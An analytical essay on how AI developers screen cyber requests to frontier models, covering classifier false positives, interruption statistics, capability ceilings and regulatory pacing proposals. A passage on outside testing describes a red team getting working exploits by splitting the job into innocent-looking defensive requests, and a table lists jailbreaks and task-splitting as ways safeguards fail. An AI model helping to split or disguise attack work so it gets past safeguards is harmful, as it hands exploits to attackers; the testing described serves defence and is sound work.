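### How the classifiers screen requests

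Anthropic checks traffic to Fable and Opus 5 in two stages. A probe screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Anthropic then combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block an exchange. It trained the language model on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by automated systems that look for ways past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out alone, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

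Anthropic set out four categories of request in July, when Fable 5 returned to sale. A request's category should determine how the classifiers treat it.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, evading security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
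| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, responding to an attack, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it |

Even a classifier that sorted every request correctly would block legitimate work, including authorised penetration testing. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also regularly carry out some of the prohibited activities, such as evading security software.

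Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By this definition, a blocked request from a penetration tester with a signed contract is not a false positive. A fall in false positives therefore does not show whether testers can do more of their work.

The safety margin blocks additional requests by design, because Anthropic sets the classifiers so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Most of the low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks fall within this margin, as do some benign ones. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, so the number of blocked requests depends on how cautious the company wants to be as well as on how good its classifiers are.

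Fallback makes each block less disruptive, since Opus 4.8 can usually answer an ordinary debugging question quite well. Customers who use the API, the interface for programmers, get no answer to a blocked request unless they have switched fallback on. For real cyber work, fallback removes nearly all of the better model's advantage. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired throughout its cyber tests of Fable 5.1, and concluded that the model performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

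### What it costs to catch more attacks

These figures are invented for illustration. Of one million sessions with a model, 1,000 come from attackers, 50,000 from security workers and 949,000 from other customers. A classifier gives each session a danger score, and each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width. The average attacker scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average for security workers and 5 above the average for other customers. The gap is smaller for security workers because their work looks much more like an attack than ordinary programming does.

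| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Stricter setting, better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' sessions caught | 900 | 990 | 990 |
| Security workers' sessions blocked | 5,600 (11%) | 21,600 (43%) | 6,000 (12%) |
| Other customers' sessions blocked | 100 | 3,600 | 100 |
| Share of all sessions blocked | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

If the developer moves from the looser setting to the stricter one, it catches 90 more attacks and blocks about 19,500 more honest sessions, or roughly 217 for each extra attack. The classifier is fairly accurate, but attackers are so rare that honest customers make up 96% of the people it blocks at the stricter setting.

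If each interruption wastes $20 of someone's time, stopping one more attack costs about $4,300. That is worthwhile if the attack would have done $1 million of damage, but not if the attacker gets the same help from an open-weight model the next day. The estimate leaves out any flaws that the blocked security workers would otherwise have found and fixed.

A better classifier makes the trade-off much easier. The last column shows an improved classifier that scores attackers one standard deviation further above both other groups. It catches as many attacks as the stricter setting and blocks only slightly more honest sessions than the looser one.

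### Published rates of interruption

When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and described them as "stricter than would be ideal". The Hacker News (2026) explained that Fable 5 redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities. The 5% covers all of these fields and includes requests that Anthropic was right to stop, so it is not a rate of false positives. It also predates the stricter classifier introduced when Fable 5 returned in July.

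Later figures are all comparisons with another model.

| Model | Reported change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July | About 85% fewer interventions expected | Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users | Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November | 55% to 60% fewer blocked requests in early tests | Fable 5.1 |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the figure for Fable 5.1. Kelly described it as a 60% reduction in false positives, which would be a stronger result, because a classifier can also intervene less by missing more attacks. Pogorelec gives the lower end of the range for Fable 5.2. If the reductions for the two Fable upgrades multiply, Fable 5.2 interrupts people 16% to 18% as often as Fable 5 did. That is close to the 15% expected of Opus 5, even though Fable 5.2 is much more capable.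 The calculation is rough, since Anthropic may have measured the two reductions on different customers and kinds of request.

Anthropic's biology safeguards also started out unusually broad. The company knew that Fable 5's safeguards would block many legitimate biology questions, and accepted this so that it could release the model for other uses. By September it expected biology and medical questions to trigger 85% fewer interventions.

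Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives the best measure of lost quality, because they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line, Fable scored 5.1 points lower. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Anthropic published the gap itself, and attributes it to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to security. According to paddo, some customers believed in July that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less intelligent. An outside tester found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

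The models themselves rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 prompts on sensitive but acceptable subjects through the API with the production safeguards off, and it refused none of them. Fable 5 had refused 0.01%. So the classifiers probably cause most of the interruptions, and a low refusal rate in a system card is a poor guide to how often customers are interrupted.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", but it did not publish how often they block legitimate work. If Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's programming tool), the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue. If the task is running through the API, it stops.

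In its safety overview, OpenAI also reported that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals and handles unsafe requests more safely. Both statements can be true because this one is about the model's own answers and the other is mostly about the checks around the model. A customer could find Astra more willing to help than Sol and still have more tasks interrupted.

### What the average hides

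A developer can redirect fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model and still make its product almost useless for security work. Suppose it redirects 4% of one million sessions, or 40,000. If security workers account for 50,000 sessions, including all the redirected ones, they lose the better model in 80% of their sessions, while other users never notice the safeguards.

In the first days after launch, some security workers reported that the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. In a CSO article reposted by longform.social, Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic's list, published a few weeks later, classifies incident response as benign. SC Media carried a complaint that even reading a blog post could set off the safeguards,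 and another from the security researcher Matt Suiche that asking for "secure code" did so. These individual experiences show that the classifiers made such mistakes, but not how often.

Programming tests are better evidence that the interruptions were concentrated in certain kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The rate varied widely among benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. Anyone who used Fable 5 mainly for work like that was getting Opus 4.8 the whole time. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had started storing traffic, which made the problem even harder for outsiders to measure.

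Counting sessions also doesn't measure how much work an interruption disrupts. A session might be a single question or an agent working for hours, and longer sessions give the classifiers more chances to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one step in 1,000, and mistakes are independent, a ten-step task has about a 1% chance of interruption and a 500-step task has about a 39% chance. Fable's main advantage over cheaper models is on long, complex tasks, so the customers with the most reason to pay for it are also more likely to be interrupted partway through a task.

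The average also falls if the most frequently blocked customers leave, even when the classifiers haven't changed. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A survey of security workers, including those who had given up on Fable, would be more informative than a count of the remaining sessions.

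### Fewer interruptions on a weaker model

The 85% reduction for Opus 5 cannot be credited entirely to better safeguards, because Anthropic had also changed its policy to permit searches of source code, which left the classifiers fewer kinds of request to block. A developer can reduce interruptions by selling a less dangerous model and permitting more kinds of request, without improving its classifiers.

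The new policy also helped some defenders much more than others. Anthropic still blocks searches of compiled programs, and thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that this favours companies that share only compiled versions of their software. Such a company can use Opus 5 to check its own code, but a hospital that buys the software cannot use the public model to check it in the same way.

There is some evidence that the classifiers improved too. Opus 5's safeguards caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests as Fable 5's and held up about as well against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls per task and go back and retry whenever it was blocked. But they blocked much less purely defensive coding, such as patching known flaws, which Anthropic had never meant to prohibit. thezvi noted that the classifiers' trigger rate on FrontierBench, a set of difficult technical tasks, fell from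 42% to 5%. The classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, a competitor's model, never triggered in the same comparison.

thezvi asked why Anthropic could not apply the same improvement to Fable. In September it partly did. Fable 5.1 permitted searches of source code and produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But its classifiers still triggered more often than Opus 5's, and Anthropic gave the reason: because Fable 5.1 was more capable at cyber work, it had chosen a wider safety margin. This is the most direct evidence in Anthropic's record that, with classifiers of roughly the same quality, greater capability leads to more blocked work. Even so, Fable 5.1 interrupted people less than Fable 5 had.

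It is hard to tell how much protection the wider margin added. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in Anthropic's test of coverage, so the test could not have shown any further improvement. To judge whether a safeguard has improved, a tester would have to put the old and new versions on the same model, give them the same mix of legitimate requests, and have equally skilled attackers try to get past both. Anthropic came close to this for defensive coding, where it replayed the same sample of past traffic against several models' safeguards.

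Outside testers of Fable 5.1 found a weakness that stricter settings would do little to fix. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce exploits for published flaws. The firm never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, the firm split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as fixing a flaw and writing a test for the fix, without telling the model their purpose. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the crucial steps.

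Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. If a future model could contribute more through such fragments, Anthropic would have to find a way to connect them across separate conversations or start blocking them. To connect them, it would have to monitor customers more, and blocking them would stop programmers from doing some of the most ordinary software security work.

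## What a fixed ceiling would mean for releasing models

If a developer kept the cyber capability it offers the public at one level for years while its models kept improving, it would have to decide how to sell those models. It could block certain requests, restrict certain customers, sell a weaker version, or delay release. How hard this choice is depends on whether the ceiling is absolute or relative.

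### Three generations under each kind of ceiling

On a hypothetical scale, a model at level 60 can carry out attacks up to difficulty 60. A model at level 20 is already on sale without restrictions, and its three successors reach 40, 60 and 80. An absolute ceiling allows public access to capabilities up to level 30. A relative ceiling allows public access up to the level of other widely available models, which are one generation behind.

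| Generation | Model's level | Absolute ceiling: public gets | Withheld | Relative ceiling: public gets | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| 4, if capability has stopped rising | 80 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 0 |

Under the absolute ceiling, the developer withholds more capability with each generation, while under the relative one it always withholds 20 points because the public level rises as fast as the models do. In the first generation, though, the relative ceiling gives the public 10 points less than the absolute one, since rivals have not yet reached 30.

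If capability stops rising at 80, a developer under the absolute ceiling of 30 must still withhold 50 points from every later model, so restrictions stop growing but never loosen. Under the relative ceiling, rivals catch up and the restrictions disappear one generation later. A capability limit would therefore eventually leave customers unrestricted only if the ceiling were relative or if the limit were below the ceiling. For example, if models had stalled at 25, the absolute ceiling would never have restricted anyone.

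A jailbreak can unlock the points that developers withhold. If every developer kept to the absolute ceiling, an attacker who got past all the safeguards would gain 10 points in the first generation and 50 in the third. Developers would need safeguards that fail less often with each generation, even though the ceiling stayed the same.

Lifting the ceiling later is also dangerous. *On restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, which is about AI in general, raises a concern about "overhangs", where capability builds up and then harms a civilisation that has not adapted to it. A developer that dropped the absolute ceiling after the third generation would give the public 50 new points at once, whereas the relative ceiling never rises by more than 20 at a time.

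### Five ways to stay under the ceiling

| Policy | Who bears most of the cost | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback on cyber requests only | Security workers, and programmers whose harmless requests look suspicious | Customers who ask for dangerous help | Attackers jailbreak the model or split the task into innocent pieces |
| Identity-based tiers | People without credentials or time to apply | Anonymous attackers | Thieves take over honest accounts, applicants lie, insiders turn |
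| Weaker public model | Every customer | Jailbreaks, since there is little to unlock | Better tools and bigger budgets get more out of the same model |
| Delayed release | Everyone who has to wait, and the developer, which loses sales | Attacks on flaws that defenders fix in the meantime | The delay ends before most machines have the fixes |
| No release | Everyone outside the company | All misuse by customers | Thieves steal the model, or it misbehaves inside the company |

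Fallback affects the fewest customers, because those who never do security work keep the best model for nearly everything. But the fallback model must already exist and fit under the ceiling. In the example, that is the old model at 20, so flagged customers get 10 points less than the ceiling allows. By the third generation, their flagged requests go to a model three generations old. To offer something better, the developer would have to build a modern model that is still poor at cyberattacks. Anthropic's experience with Opus suggests that leaving cyber tasks out of training works for about one generation.

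Identity-based tiers keep the ceiling low for unvetted users while giving defenders more capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's levels of trusted access in effect set separate ceilings for vetted customers. As models improve, each approved account becomes more valuable to a thief, because it gives access to capability 10 points above the ceiling at first and 50 points above it by the third generation. The developer would probably have to keep tightening its checks on people it had already approved, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

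Releasing a weaker public model has the great advantage that it doesn't depend on recognising bad requests. But cyber skill tends to rise with general skill. None of the three models in the example would qualify for release, so students, office workers and programmers would have to keep using roughly the old generation to keep exploits from a small number of attackers. The protection also weakens over time, because a model that is under the ceiling today may exceed it once tokens are cheaper and attackers can afford more of them.

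Under an absolute ceiling, delaying a release makes little sense unless the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards, because a model at 80 will still be at 80 a year later. Under a relative ceiling, the same model becomes acceptable as soon as rivals catch up, which could take well under a year if open-weight models stay as close behind as they were in 2026.

Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it but leaves other dangers, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Westover (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that someone could also steal an unreleased model or the methods for building it. Westover adds that rules against dangerous releases give companies a reason to release less and to run fewer cyber tests. Outsiders might then know less about what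 the best models can do and feel safer than they are. Mozilla also could not use a model kept inside the company to fix Firefox.

Developers can combine these policies, as OpenAI did when it used delay and tiers to release Astra despite its Critical rating. For an absolute ceiling, the most plausible combination is fallback plus tiers, since the other three policies take much more away from people who pose no danger. This combination also relies most on safeguards working.

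### Who would set the level

At present each developer mostly sets its own level through capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in companies' policies. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Developers know their models best, but they lose money if they set the level low.

A legislature could set the ceiling instead, though lawmakers may prefer to specify an amount of harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that Politico obtained. The bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same amounts.

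Under a limit on harm, the permitted level of capability would change with the world's defences. A model that could do $1 billion of damage this year might do much less next year if hospitals and power companies patched their systems. The permitted capability would then rise, but it would have to fall again if people started running more badly written software. A ceiling should arguably adjust in this way, but testers would have to estimate the state of the world's defences as well as the model's skill.

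### Measuring a skill that attackers and defenders share

A model must find a flaw before it can fix it, so a ceiling on how well public models find flaws would limit repairs too.

Limiting exploit writing is better than limiting the ability to find flaws. A ceiling on exploit writing would have separated Opus 5 from Mythos 5, which were nearly equal at finding flaws, although it would still somewhat hinder defenders who need exploits for their own tests.

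An absolute ceiling also needs a test that stays equally hard for years. Suppose the rule is that public models must not write working exploits for an up-to-date browser. If browsers get harder to attack, a stronger model can comply with the same rule, so the ceiling rises without anyone changing the rule. If testers instead used the same version of Firefox every year, people would publish its flaws, later models would learn them in training, and a high score would no longer demonstrate skill. Keeping the flaws secret would prevent this but leave real users exposed to them. Testers could keep the flaws in artificial programs secret without exposing users, but those programs are less like the software that attackers face.

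Testers should also attack the product as sold, with its safeguards on. For example, a model might pass if ten skilled testers, with 500 hours and $50,000 of model use between them, could not get a working exploit for any program on a private list. The numbers are only illustrative, but the rule would have to state some budget, because almost any safeguard looks strong against a tester who gives up quickly. The test becomes relative if testers ignore exploits they can also get from freely available models.

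### Amodei's proposals for testing and blocking

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above some threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism.

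His November essay went further, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out what he wants from legislation.

| Principle | What it would require | Effect on public cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | None directly |
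| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine models for cyber, biological and other risks, and the government can block them | Could act as a ceiling |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have | None directly, but they could check whether a company keeps to its ceiling |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model may not help build its successors for an initial period | Slows all capabilities |
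| Pacing the frontier | The law moderates how fast AI advances across the industry | Slows all capabilities |

Only the testing principle mentions cybersecurity. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block deployment. By November, he also wanted it to be able to block internal training and use, which would cover the theft and misbehaviour that a ban on public release does not address.

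To pace development, he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security". In the three-generation example, a developer whose model reached 80 could go ahead only by showing that its safeguards had improved to match. The rule makes further progress conditional rather than holding capability at a fixed level. It would act as a cyber ceiling only if one of the thresholds concerned cyber attacks and the required safeguards kept the capability available to the public below a stated level.

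Westover mainly objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, companies would press them to approve, and the process could end up legitimising dangerous work. Regulators might also favour one company over another. Westover thinks that waiting for a threshold risks slowing down too late, even with perfect judgement.

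This is a strong objection to relying on such arguments about loss of control. It applies less to a narrow cyber rule, because testers can try to extract an exploit and see whether they succeed. It still partly applies, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that a better attacker would fail.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sees "many huge problems" with a government power to block models but supports it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, also estimates how long the general limits would delay AI progress. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next. If that wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, the median delay in Lifland's model would be about two months for fully automated AI research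 and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic's own experiment with a 14-day wait, if continued, would delay these by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

These estimates are very uncertain, and none is specific to cyber skill. Still, they suggest that the waiting periods would not spare developers for long from having to withhold a growing share of capability. Suppose a general limit halved the pace of progress, so that by the time of the third generation the best model had reached 60 instead of 80. Under an absolute ceiling of 30, developers would then withhold 30 points rather than 50.

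The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, that an auditor check the figures, and that companies then move most of the chips away from making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their worked example, the share of computing power used for improving capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for safeguard classifiers rises from 4% to 11%. If that led to better classifiers, it could spare customers some interruptions. Auditors can also count chips more easily than they can measure cyber skill. But such a cap puts no ceiling on what a model can do, so the public version could still become more dangerous, though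 later than it would without the cap.

### US pre-release testing in late 2026

The United States already tests some models before release, but mostly without a legal standard they must pass. Anthropic has promised the government early access to important new models, and Axios reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that officials could also stop a model already on sale.

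Other parts of the system are voluntary or require only disclosure. Amodei credited an executive order from President Trump with moving "incrementally" towards a larger government role. He says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies, also advocates embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the companies agreed under the accord to establish safety standards and best practices. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that Amodei describes as transparency legislation, which is different from requiring permission to release a model.

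The government can in practice stop a model because of its cyber capability, but it has not published the level at which it will do so. Developers and customers therefore cannot tell whether the standard is absolute, relative or different for each company. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to keep a wide safety margin, as Anthropic did after June.

Congress could publish a standard, but legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses in January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

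Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. States could then set different ceilings on cyber capability, and a developer would have to sell different versions in different states or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with the law, so a developer could still be sued over a model that passed the government's test.

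### Limits measured by perplexity

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed another kind of limit. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

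The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it has not seen in training and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The pretraining loss is the average surprise at the tokens that actually follow, and perplexity is another way to write the same quantity:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

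perplexity = e^loss

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first actual token, and so on. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a week earlier and called for limits based partly on them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). OpenAI thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. In *People must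 remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because the proposal would halt progress until developers had demonstrated their safeguards. But without a specified limit or anyone assigned to check compliance, nobody can yet tell how much it would restrict developers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Developers can change a model's loss by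 adjusting how they train or test it. And a cap on loss would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives some of Kaplan's figures. The index combines scores on many tests of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
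| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Each company measures loss with its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' loss curves but not the loss values.

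Perplexity looks even less suitable for cyber capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score nearly tripled during the last few months of that period. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all of that improvement. Such a limit probably could not distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the far more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber either, if the two started from the same pretrained model.

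Mowshowitz still finds the metric highly useful for tracking progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural one for many kinds of limit. A colleague thought it much better than counting computing power alone, because developers have learned to get more from the same number of chips. These are reasons to treat perplexity as an early warning that a new model may be stronger in every field, including cyber attack, and should be tested more carefully. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. None of these is a measure of cyber skill, so even his version would limit cyber capability only as a side effect.

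Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the debate suffers because nobody has settled what pacing would mean or how to enforce it, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version as a result. A ceiling on cyber capability is at least easier to picture than a limit on intelligence. It could begin with one category of work, such as writing exploits, that both large developers already withhold from the public.

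### Whether one developer can hold a ceiling alone

An attacker will use the best model available, so the level that matters for public safety is the highest one any developer offers:

attackers' level = max(developer A's public level, developer B's public level, …)

In the third generation, the leading model is at 80 and rivals freely offer 60. Attackers can therefore get 60 whether the leader keeps its own ceiling at 30 or raises it to 60, but raising it gives the leader's customers 30 more points. Only the last 20 points are worth withholding on safety grounds, which is the amount a relative ceiling would withhold. A developer acting alone can thus delay attackers by roughly one generation, and only if it is in the lead. An absolute ceiling would protect people for longer only if every developer kept to it, including developers of open-weight models.

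The formula doesn't account for how rivals reached 60. Westover thinks China's progress depends partly on American progress, and that the American lead is therefore larger than it looks. If rivals learn from a leader's public answers, for instance by distillation, a leader that withholds exploits may also slow them down. Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation, tighter controls on chip exports and stronger security for model parameters, which would all help keep rivals' level low. Some attackers will also prefer a convenient service to running a model themselves, so withholding help that is available elsewhere may still stop a few of the less capable ones.

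Amodei gives another reason to act alone, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted similar arrangements for cyber access in 2026, but both faced the same dangers and the same government, so the similarity is weak evidence that either copied the other.

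Neither company's leaders think voluntary restraint is enough. Amodei warned that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if the rest behaved perfectly. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and said its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position. It had already asked for common measurements and incident reporting that month in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Lifland doubts that even a national law would be enough to make the risks of AI very small, because that would take many years of slower progress and the American lead over China is much shorter. For cyber capability alone, a national law might achieve more, since a lead of several months is long enough to patch software that updates itself, though it would do little to protect old routers.

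### What would justify raising it

Better safeguards are a reason to release a stronger model, but not to raise the ceiling. If a new classifier reliably keeps the public version at 30, the developer can release a model at 80 without giving the public any more attacking power. Raising the ceiling from 30 to 40 means deciding to allow the public 10 more points. Amodei's condition of matching safeguards and OpenAI's condition of sufficient safeguards mostly concern the release of stronger models.

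A rival's release is a weak reason to raise the ceiling, because the same help could still do harm. Evidence that the software itself had become harder to attack would be a stronger reason. Before raising the ceiling from 30 to 40, a developer could run its best model, still withheld from the public, on widely used programs and count the flaws that a public model could exploit at 40 but not at 30. If few remained unfixed, and most machines had installed the fixes for the rest, the extra 10 points would give attackers little.

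The answer would differ from program to program, and a developer that waited for every old router to be patched would never raise the ceiling. The developer would do better to raise it for particular kinds of work and targets, as Anthropic did when it let the public search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled programs.

Raising the ceiling in small steps would also leave time to notice a mistake. A developer that controls access to its model can lower the ceiling again, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 in June. Attackers would still keep any exploits they had already obtained. Anyone who publishes a model's parameters cannot undo the release, so they should want much stronger evidence that the world's software is ready.
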